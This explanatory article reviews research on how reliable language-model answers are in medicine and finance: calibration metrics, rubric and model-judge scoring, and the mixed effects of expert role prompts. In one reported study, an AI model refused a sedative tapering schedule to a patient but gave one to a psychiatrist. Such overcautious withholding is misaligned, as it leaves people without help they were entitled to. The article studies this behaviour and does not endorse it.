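# Reliability of language model answers in expert domains such as medicine and finance

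## How the reliability of an expert answer is measured

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write replies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them for questions they would once have taken to a doctor or a financial adviser. In early 2026, more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models. How reliable the answers are depends on the model, the wording of the request and what counts as a good answer. Researchers measure reliability in several ways and often get conflicting results.

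### Role prompts and where they sit

Many users and companies tell a language model to answer as an expert, an instruction called a role prompt or persona prompt. To measure its effect, researchers ask the same question with and without the role, using the answer without it as the baseline. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, using 1,140 questions and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is much weaker than newer models.

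| Field | Question | Baseline | Role prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Chest pain for three days, worse on the stairs: is it a reason to worry? | Neutral instruction, no role | "You are an experienced cardiologist" |
| Finance | "How does raising interest rates actually bring down inflation?" | Neutral instruction, no role | "You are an expert economist" |

A role can be assigned in the system prompt, which the company or developer running the model writes before the conversation starts, or in the user message, which the person types. An example in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the guide to current Claude models, puts the role in the system prompt and the question in the user message. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests opening the developer's instructions with a section on the assistant's identity, and states that OpenAI's models give those instructions priority over the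 user's. A clinic's chatbot would therefore normally have its role in the system prompt, while someone at home who types "answer as a cardiologist" puts it in the user message.

An instruction's position in the prompt can change the result. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test that moved the same block of essay rules from the system prompt to the user message. Claude Haiku's compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points, Gemini Flash's fell by 8.7, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. The test used writing rules rather than roles assigned to the model, but its results are a reason for caution in applying findings from one position to the other.

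Companies' own advice on roles is mixed. Anthropic's current guide recommends giving a model a role to focus its behaviour and tone. In *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025), the company said heavy-handed roles are often unnecessary with modern models. It suggested asking for an analysis of the portfolio focused on risk tolerance and long-term growth instead of writing "You are a financial advisor". Neither guide gives accuracy figures.

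### Four properties of an answer

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference answer. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A model can have one without the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated even though it gets three in ten answers wrong.

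Reliability also depends on whether an answer is complete. Wu and colleagues designed a test to measure both errors of commission, where a model gives advice it should not have given, and errors of omission, where it leaves out advice it should have given. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Specialists then rated how far each action's benefit outweighed its harm. Errors of commission lower precision, the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, while errors of omission lower recall, the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. An answer that recommends only one appropriate action has perfect precision, even if it omits others. Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had the potential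 for severe harm in 37% of cases.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores what an answer gets wrong and what it leaves out on separate scales. In one test case, a patient on a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for cutting down. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus 4.6, since succeeded by newer versions, warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, but refused to give a schedule. When the same problem came from a psychiatrist, all five answers included one. The average omission score, on a scale from 0 to 4 where higher is worse, was 2.0 for the patient and 0.2 for the psychiatrist. A check for false statements would not have detected this difference. The seriousness of the omission is somewhat debatable, since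 Gringras's own reference answer treats a ten-day schedule as an incomplete emergency measure.

Clarity is whether the reader can follow the answer. Xiao and colleagues scored it separately from accuracy and depth. The separate scores showed that role prompts raised depth and lowered clarity, while the overall average hardly changed.

### Confidence figures, ECE and AUROC

To measure calibration, a researcher needs a confidence figure for each answer, and there are three common places to get one.

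A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, usually with a correction for length because long answers otherwise score low. The result measures how likely the wording is more than whether the claim is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word in it is likely.

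The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This is the figure an ordinary user can see, but it changes with the wording of the request, and the GPT-4-era models that Xiong and colleagues tested mostly stated values between 80% and 100%.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If four out of five repeat answers name the same illness as the original, the confidence is 80%. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 100%. Because the three methods can give different figures for the same answer, a calibration result applies only to the kind of confidence the researchers tested.

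The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It gives six of them 90% confidence and gets four of those right, so accuracy is 67%, the gap is 23 points, and the group contributes 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.14. It gives the other four 60% confidence and gets three right, so accuracy is 75%, the gap is 15 points, and the group contributes 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The ECE is the sum of the two contributions, 0.20. A lower ECE means better calibration, and an ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy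 in every group.

The same ten answers show the weaknesses of ECE. Average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 70%, so the model is overconfident by 8 points overall, and putting all ten answers in a single group would give an ECE of 0.08 instead of 0.20. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists among the known limitations that ECE depends on the grouping and that a model can get a low ECE by being highly confident in every answer when most of them are right. A model that gave 70% confidence to each of the ten answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores would not help a user tell which three were wrong.

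AUROC measures that ability to tell answers apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in four pairs and the same confidence in eleven, so the AUROC is 9.5/21, or 0.45. That is slightly worse than guessing, because the answers at 60% were right more often than those at 90%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten points to every confidence figure would change the ECE but not the AUROC. AUROC works for any score that should separate two groups, including scores from software meant to detect AI-written text.

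Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such figures in any of them.

### How medicine and finance differ as tests

In medicine, too much caution and too little have very different consequences, most clearly in triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines under-triage as advice to wait when a condition needs medical attention, and over-triage as urging immediate attention for a condition that does not need it. Most of the paper's clinical reviewers thought over-triage unlikely to harm a patient. If two models each get 90 out of 100 triage cases right, they have the same accuracy even if one sends ten people with tension headaches to hospital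 and the other tells ten people with heart attacks to stay at home. A good triage test reports the two kinds of error separately, because a model that sent everybody to hospital would miss no emergency but would be useless. Wu and colleagues address the problem by giving severe errors more weight than mild ones.

Financial questions are harder to mark for a different reason. The right answer often depends on facts that the question leaves out. The amount an American may pay into a 401(k), a workplace pension, changes in most years and doesn't apply in Britain, which has different accounts, allowances and tax year dates. Whether to repay a mortgage early depends on the interest rate, the penalties, and the person's savings and other debts. The best reply may be to ask the user for the missing facts, which would count as wrong on a test with one reference answer. Questions about how interest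 rates affect inflation are much easier to score because the explanation is broadly the same for everyone.

Forecasts are also hard to score, because researchers cannot check a prediction about a share price until the date arrives. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of reliability, since well-calibrated forecasts made with 70% confidence should be wrong three times in ten. Researchers can avoid the wait by asking about past dates, but the model's training text may include the outcome.

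### What each kind of test can miss

Multiple-choice exams are cheap to run and easy to mark, and they supply most of the headline figures about AI and medicine. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, on 3,076 medical questions, first with the answer choices and then, where the format allowed, without them. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. As a rough test of memory, they also showed the models only the choices and asked for the question. The strongest of the fourteen could reconstruct about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the rest, so memorised questions do not explain the high scores. The study did not include the strongest models now available, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

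*ROUNDS* (2026) reports a similar drop on diagnosis questions, from 76.9% to 57.0% across seven models, when the answer options are removed. Some of the drop may come from the marking, because a question written for four options can have several defensible answers without them. *ClinEdge* (2026) is a counterexample. It gave seven models six difficult patient cases in both formats, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format, ten in favour of the free answer and six in favour of multiple choice. The sample is small, however, and six of the ten changes came from a single case about the neck. The large drops are better evidence for ordinary exam questions, but they do not show that scores fall by the same amount for every kind of case.

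The leading way to mark free-text answers is with a rubric, a scoring guide that experts write for each question. The best-known example is HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 with scoring criteria from a large panel of physicians. Farrow and colleagues took answers by OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, inserted one clinical error into each, and scored both versions. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the rubric scores ranked original answers above altered ones with an AUROC of only 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although clinicians agreed that they were important. A rubric covers only the facts its writers thought to include, and nobody can list every wrong dose in advance. Criteria aimed at known types of error helped, but they also led the grader to flag real studies as invented.

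Expert graders do not always agree. Borgohain and Mariathas examined 29,511 HealthBench grading cases, each a single criterion applied to a single answer, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written questions would therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but they could not identify a cause for most of it. Given this much disagreement, a lead of a point or two on such a test means little.

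Physicians are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of answers, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B also agrees well with physicians, but is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on general ones, so the two judges' scores are not comparable. Judges may also favour long answers and professional vocabulary. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias in their own study, where it matters a good deal because role prompts make answers longer and more technical.

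Faults in a scoring guide also affect the judge's scores. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 with a detailed protocol and found harmful omissions in 551 answers. The main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found no omission in 477 of them. Two physicians who used the same guide as Gemini agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, and Gringras attributes the missed omissions to the guide.

None of these methods shows what people do with an answer, which requires trials with real users. Gringras cites a trial by Bean and colleagues in which models working alone identified 94.9% of conditions, while people using them did no better than a control group. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians often left useful suggestions from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. Trials are slow, however, and newer models are usually available before the results appear. They are also small. Each of those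 physicians handled six cases, too few to reveal a rare but severe error. The participants worked on written cases with no patient waiting. Their plans also still had to be marked, and Wu and colleagues did this against the specialists' lists of actions, so good advice missing from a list could earn no credit.

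## Expert roles on factual test questions

Soon after ChatGPT's release, users began to share prompts that open with "Act as a" and the name of a profession. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this habit into a method in *ExpertPrompting*, proposing that a model would answer like a distinguished expert if the prompt described one in detail.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, write a new expert description for every request. The prompt paired three example requests with suitable experts: an environmental scientist for the effects of deforestation, an astronomer for a phrase about an eclipse, and a linguist for the parts of speech in a sentence. The new request came next, and the model wrote a description in the same style. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it wrote a paragraph about a physicist who understands protons, neutrons, electron shells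 and nuclear forces. The researchers then put this paragraph in front of the request and asked GPT-3.5 for an answer. Besides naming a profession, such a description lists much of what a good answer should cover.

GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers and preferred the expert version in 48.5% and the plain version in 23%. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108. A fixed line asking the model to imagine being an expert in the field did not change the length. Xu and colleagues thought the extra length might indicate thoroughness, but it may simply have swayed GPT-4's judgment, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) describes a test of the method on reasoning questions with known answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 1%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

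### Testing 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, ran a much broader test of accuracy. They tested 162 roles, made up of 112 occupations and 50 relationships such as mother or friend. Their 2,410 questions came from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge, and covered 26 subjects, including clinical knowledge, professional medicine, accounting and economics. The models answered with no role, with a role assigned to the model ("You are a lawyer") and with a role assigned to the person it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer").

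The nine models came from four families: Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download, from 2024 or earlier. No role improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount compared with having no role. Most made no difference, and some lowered accuracy. Larger models were not consistently less affected by harmful roles. None of the 162 roles affected Qwen2.5 at either 7 or 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size), while more roles lowered accuracy in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in the smaller models.

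Matching the role to the subject raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. A model given a lawyer role would answer about four more law questions per thousand correctly than one given an unrelated role.

An average effect near zero can hide large effects on individual questions, so Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the best role for each question could be predicted. Choosing the most successful role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but this exaggerates the benefit, because random guessing would almost always find the right answer to a four-option question in 162 attempts.

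Choosing a successful role in advance was much harder. One method picked the role whose wording was closest to the question. Another used a small trained model to identify the question's subject and picked the role that had done best on that subject in earlier questions. A third trained a model to predict the successful roles directly. Most of these methods barely beat a random choice, and on Qwen2.5 they did worse. Failure to recognise the subject does not explain the poor results, because the second method identified it correctly 78% of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the effect of a role may be largely unpredictable. This would make sense if a role mostly changes answers that were only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

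Later work found somewhat better results for expert roles. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models from 2024 on 27 tasks, including sets of health, business and economics questions. Depending on the model and the type of role, an expert role either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B with moderately detailed roles written for each question, such as "expert in ancient history", which raised accuracy in 37% of tasks and significantly lowered it in none. With Gemma 2 27B, very narrow roles lowered accuracy in 22% of tasks and raised it in 11%.

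Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. In the worst case, this lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. A fall in accuracy after adding a role may therefore have little to do with the expertise it describes.

### Gains and losses by type of task

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (March 2026) proposed in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that the results conflict because a role helps with some kinds of task and harms others. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, the larger Mixtral 8x7B and two small reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All six are far weaker than the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

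Eight of the twelve roles were experts, including a mathematician, a software engineer and a humanities scholar, and four were general characters, such as a critic and a safety monitor. None was a doctor or a financial adviser. Claude Opus 4.6 used the ExpertPrompting template to write each description in three lengths, of about 150, 75 and 5 tokens. The shortest description of the mathematician was "You are a mathematician."

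On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest role descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. The full test has 14,042 questions, so even the smaller drop means about 500 more wrong answers, too many to be due to chance.

The results were mixed on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, where a model judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. The longest roles raised scores by 0.65 for extraction (pulling specified information out of a text) and by 0.60 for STEM, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. These figures are much less reliable than those for MMLU because each category has only ten requests. Qwen2.5 7B's coding scores, 7.40 without a role and 6.75 with one, have error margins of 0.58 and 1.0. The detailed results for that model also show a gain in extraction of 0.20 instead of 0.65.

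Assigning a model an expert role can make it get a simple calculation wrong. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a role, the model counted one outcome out of 36 below 3, a pair of ones, and answered 35/36. With the mathematician role, whose longer versions include an instruction to double-check every calculation, it counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" below 3, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5.

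The effects varied widely between models, as the averages for five of the six show. In these averages, each category of questions is paired with the role that Hu and colleagues judged the best match.

| Model | MMLU, no role | MMLU, matched role | MT-Bench, no role | MT-Bench, matched role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
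| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

Qwen2.5 7B's entire drop in accuracy on MMLU came from questions that had no matching expert role. Accuracy stayed at 68.3% on STEM questions with the STEM role and at 63.6% on humanities questions with the humanities role. Hu and colleagues had no expert role for social sciences or the remaining subjects, so they used the "helpful assistant" description instead. With that description, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 78.1% on social sciences and from 76.4% to 70.7% on the remaining subjects. These results are poor evidence that an expert role harms recall in its own field, at least for Qwen.

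### Does a role crowd out recall?

Hu and colleagues attribute their results to how developers train models. A model learns most of its factual knowledge in the first stage, pretraining. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, adopt a tone, keep to a format and refuse harmful requests. They suggest that assigning a role pushes the model towards the behaviour it learned in later training, which improves style and safety but interferes with the recall of facts.

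Some of Hu and colleagues' results fit this account. Longer roles lowered MMLU scores more than shorter ones did, but also improved safety results more. A long "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate on one set of 79 harmful prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from the shortest version. Llama 3.1, which they consider the most responsive to system prompts, had the largest drop in MMLU score among the three ordinary models in the table, and it also refused more harmful requests.

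Mistral's writing score fell from 8.05 to 7.45 and its extraction score fell from 8.98 to 6.25, although the theory predicts gains in both.

The scoring method may also account for part of the loss on MMLU. Hu and colleagues took whichever letter (A, B, C or D) the model gave the highest probability as its answer, rather than having it write one. With the "helpful assistant" role, Llama 3.1's score on social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. This suggests that the added text disturbed the choice of letter, and the model might still have given the right answer in a sentence.

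Roles do not seem to improve instruction-following in general, even in newer and larger models. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and rewrote each request with and without it. They added rules that a program could check, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Adding the role lowered the share of answers that obeyed every rule in all eight models, by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 29 for Gemini 3 Flash. The drop remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for the length of the answers.

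In one of their examples, the model was asked to write an emergency guideline for heart failure without using any commas. The answer written without a role followed the instructions, while the one written as a cardiologist broke them and included a made-up reference. A narrower version of Hu and colleagues' explanation could still fit this evidence. A role is itself an instruction, and following it may compete with other instructions as well as with recall.

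Expert roles may lower accuracy partly because they add text to the prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues showed that even adding a colour preference can reduce performance. Hu and colleagues compared expert roles with randomly chosen ones, which helps to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having any role. On Qwen2.5 7B, the random roles lowered MMLU accuracy to 66.9%, a larger drop than the expert roles caused. A neutral passage of the same length would be a better control for the added text.

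Bias in the model judge could explain some of the gains. When Mistral graded its own answers one at a time, it rated the mathematician's version higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. When a separate judge, Qwen3 32B, did the grading, the same role lowered Mistral's maths score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's bias towards long, step-by-step answers even when they are wrong, a bias Qwen3 may share in a milder form. They accept that the STEM role adds no knowledge and scores higher because its answers are structured more like those the judge rates highly.

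*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) identifies one way a role can change a model's factual answers. Each role was a kind of student, and the prompts differed by one word, such as "good" or "bad". The researchers found questions that a model with 1 billion parameters answered correctly under one role and wrongly under another, then copied internal values from the successful run into the failed one to see which parts of the model restored the right answer. Early layers turned the role word into a richer representation, which attention layers in the middle of the model used to shape the answer. The study did not test whether stronger instruction-following weakens recall, and its average changes in the probability of a right answer were well below one percentage point.

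### Why reasoning models gained from almost any role

Unlike the other models in Hu and colleagues' study, the two small reasoning models scored higher on MT-Bench's reasoning, code and science questions with almost any role, whether or not it suited the question. Their developers had trained them on worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and most of those answers dealt with the same three areas. R1-Distill-Llama scored 5.35 on reasoning without a role, 6.35 with the logical reasoner role and 6.24 on average across all twelve roles. On STEM, the score was higher with the random roles (6.51) than with the expert role (6.20).

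Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured passage triggers the step-by-step reasoning these models learned in training. If so, the gain comes from the extra reasoning, and the choice of expert hardly matters. This explanation is plausible but untested, because every added passage was a role. The gains did not extend to MMLU, where the expert roles lowered R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy by 18 points, possibly because scoring by letter probabilities doesn't let a model work through a problem. Current reasoning models are much stronger and usually have far broader training, so they may respond differently.

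### A switch that applies a role only where it helps

Hu and colleagues' remedy is PRISM, a trained switch that turns role-like behaviour on or off. The model writes sample requests suited to each role and answers each request with and without the role. It then compares the two answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and counts the role as helpful only if the answer written with it wins both times. This comparison guards against the bias towards long answers that appeared when Mistral graded answers separately.

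The researchers use the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that reproduces the effect of the role without any role text in the prompt. They also train a switch that turns the adapter on or off based on each new request. When the adapter is off, the original model answers unchanged. For Qwen2.5 7B, training used only 600 examples and took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

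PRISM left Qwen's MMLU accuracy at 71.7%, largely because the switch turned the adapter on for only about 6% of those questions. Qwen's average on MT-Bench rose from 7.56 to 7.76, Mistral's from 8.74 to 8.99, and Llama's from 7.23 to 7.76. Neither Mistral nor Llama lost accuracy on MMLU. However, PRISM improved safety less than a written role did. Qwen refused 60.3% of harmful requests when unchanged, 63.7% with PRISM, and 67.3% with a written role. On the two reasoning models, the switch left the adapter off for 97.6% and 99.4% of requests, so little changed.

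PRISM's task is easier than that of Zheng and colleagues' selection methods, which partly explains why it succeeded where they failed. It has to recognise which kinds of request benefit from a change of style, whereas they had to pick the best of 162 roles for each exam question. Even so, PRISM's switch matched the model's own judgements only 68.8% of the time, and those judgements can be wrong when the model has the facts wrong. PRISM also requires access to a model's weights, so people who use ChatGPT or Claude cannot install it. They can get some of the same benefit by asking factual questions without a role and adding one only when they want a particular style.

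### Medical and financial questions, and newer models

The most direct test of a doctor role on medical exam questions used very small models. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of three medical tests. Each question appeared in five wordings, one of which gave the model the role of a practising physician. On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, Phi-3 Mini scored 44.5% with the original wording and 26.5% with the physician role. Mistral 7B's score fell from 45.5% to 34.0%.

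Hariprasad concluded that the role consistently reduced accuracy, but the detailed results include exceptions. Llama 3.2 scored almost the same on MedQA with and without the role. Its accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, rose from 59.5% to 65.0% with the role.

The answer format probably exaggerated some of the losses. Hariprasad limited answers to ten tokens and counted replies without a valid option as wrong, so a model that began in character could run out of tokens before giving a letter. Phi-3 Mini gave no valid answer to 10.5% of its MedQA prompts, or about 105 of 1,000 across the five wordings. It gave 36 fewer right answers in the physician role than with the original wording, so invalid replies could account for the whole drop if enough of them came from that role.

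Clinical roles can also have opposite effects in different settings. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) reports gains of up to about 20% in critical care tasks and losses of similar size in primary care.

The closest evidence for finance comes from the accounting, economics and business questions in the studies by Zheng and colleagues and by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and neither tested advice about a person's own money.

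Ji and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on models from the leading companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger ones. Their main model judge rated factual correctness on open tasks higher with an expert role for GPT-5.4 (by 4.5 percentage points) and Gemini 3 Flash (by 1.6), but lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (by 4.6). When other model judges rescored 200 pairs of answers, the direction of the average change depended on the judge. It is therefore still uncertain how a role affects these models' accuracy. The fall in rule-following is much better established because a program checked it.

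## Expert roles on open questions in medicine and finance

Xiao and colleagues tested expert roles on open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They prepared 38 roles, from cardiologist and addiction counsellor to economist and corporate lawyer. Unlike exam questions, which test whether a model can pick out the right fact, open questions can have several good answers, as when someone with chest pain asks what to do and how soon.

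GPT-4o mini answered every question under four conditions. The first was the baseline, and the second was a generic expert role, a single line naming a profession. In the other two, a program chose one of the 38 prepared role prompts, which encourage specialist framing and professional terminology. The "closest role" method chose the role whose embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, was nearest to the question's. The "best-chosen role" method used embeddings only to make a shortlist, from which Google's Gemini Flash picked the most suitable role.

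Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, scored each answer out of 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced it.

| Score | Baseline | Generic expert | Closest role | Best-chosen role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 3.986 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.896 | 3.923 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.725 | 4.780 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.780 | 4.809 |
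| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.514 | 4.550 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive facts | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.922 | 3.911 |
| Reported average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.349 | 4.382 |

The best-chosen role raised depth by 0.285 points, about half a standard deviation, and lowered clarity by 0.346. Safety improved a little and accuracy fell slightly, as it often does on exams. These changes nearly cancel out, so the averages for the baseline and the best-chosen role do not differ significantly. The reported averages are not plain means of the six scores, and the paper does not explain how the scores were weighted. The plain mean is 4.33 for both conditions.

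The generic expert prompt is closest to what an ordinary user would type. It produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth and about half the loss of clarity, with no change in accuracy. However, its safety score was lower than the baseline's. Only the prepared role prompts improved safety, so a person who types "answer as a cardiologist" may not get that improvement.

### What a role changes on the page

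Answers written with the prepared roles were substantially longer. Xiao and colleagues often found extra caveats, specialist terms, structured recommendations and background in them. This table illustrates those differences with invented answers based on two questions from the study.

| Question | Illustration: no role | Illustration: expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain for three days, worse on the stairs: is it a reason to worry? | Yes. Chest pain that gets worse with effort can come from the heart, so see a doctor today. Call an ambulance if it starts at rest or comes with sweating or breathlessness. | Pain on exertion raises concern about angina, in which the coronary arteries cannot supply enough oxygen to the heart muscle. Other causes include reflux, muscle strain and a clot in the lung. You need a same-day assessment, probably with an ECG and a troponin test. Smoking, diabetes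 and high blood pressure increase the risk. Avoid exertion until a doctor has examined you, and call an ambulance if the pain starts at rest or comes with sweating or breathlessness. I cannot diagnose this remotely. |
| "How does raising interest rates actually bring down inflation?" | Borrowing costs more and saving pays more, so people and businesses spend less. Companies then find it harder to raise prices. The full effect can take a year or more. | Monetary tightening works through several transmission channels. Dearer credit reduces consumption and investment, lower asset prices reduce household wealth, and a stronger currency makes imports cheaper. Weaker aggregate demand narrows the output gap and eases pressure on prices. The lags are long and variable, and the policy is less effective against supply shocks. |

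The two versions in each pair agree on the facts. The cardiologist's version includes the tests to expect and advice to avoid exertion, but the advice to call an ambulance comes near the end. The economist's version covers more, but someone who had to ask the question may not know what an output gap is.

Newer models also tend to give deeper answers when assigned an expert role. In the study by Ji and colleagues, a role raised the depth score by 7.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 18 to 20 for four Qwen3.5 models, but made practically no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain remained after an adjustment for length, so longer answers don't fully explain it.

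One of their tasks was to write code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the answer described a generic prediction program. With "as a data scientist" added to the prompt, the answer included a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, and it had different rules for the two injuries. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

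Longer answers can also contain more invented detail. Ji and colleagues found unsupported specifics in 7.3% of the answers that the largest Qwen model wrote in an expert role. About a third of these cases were statistics, and a quarter were names of people, institutions or other entities. The researchers did not check the details, so some may be true. Unsupported specifics were more common with a role than without one, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. This suggests that an expert role leads to more unsupported claims mainly by making answers longer.

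### Advice and explanation

Xiao and colleagues divided their questions into advisory questions, which ask for guidance, and conceptual questions, which ask for an explanation. On the 850 advisory questions, the best-chosen role scored 4.403 and the baseline 4.376. On the 284 conceptual questions, the role scored 4.319 and the baseline 4.435. Caution and structure can help someone decide what to do about a symptom, but a few plain sentences may be more useful to someone who wants to understand interest rates.

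The results also differed by field. The best-chosen role raised the average from 4.394 to 4.457 in medicine and from 4.389 to 4.445 in psychology. In finance the baseline scored highest, at 4.364, as it did in law, science and technology. According to the paper, this may be because the medical and psychological questions were mostly requests for advice, while those in finance and the other fields more often called for explanation.

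Question type is probably only part of the reason. The best-chosen role gained 0.027 points on advisory questions overall. If only question type mattered, even a field made up entirely of advisory questions would gain no more than that, but medicine gained 0.063. There are also too few explanatory questions to make up most of the other four fields, unless those fields are much smaller than medicine and psychology. Caution may matter more in medicine, where a missed warning can be fatal.

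The paper does not give separate scores for advisory questions about finance, such as whether to repay a mortgage early. Its finance result is therefore weak evidence about personal money advice. The gain in medicine is statistically solid but small, about a sixteenth of a point on a five-point scale.

### How far to trust the scores

All the answers in the study came from one small model, and the researchers wrote the questions. Claude Haiku rated the answers' accuracy, and no doctor or financial adviser checked the facts. However, the lack of a gain is consistent with *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025), in which seven doctor roles made no significant difference to six models' accuracy on medical test questions.

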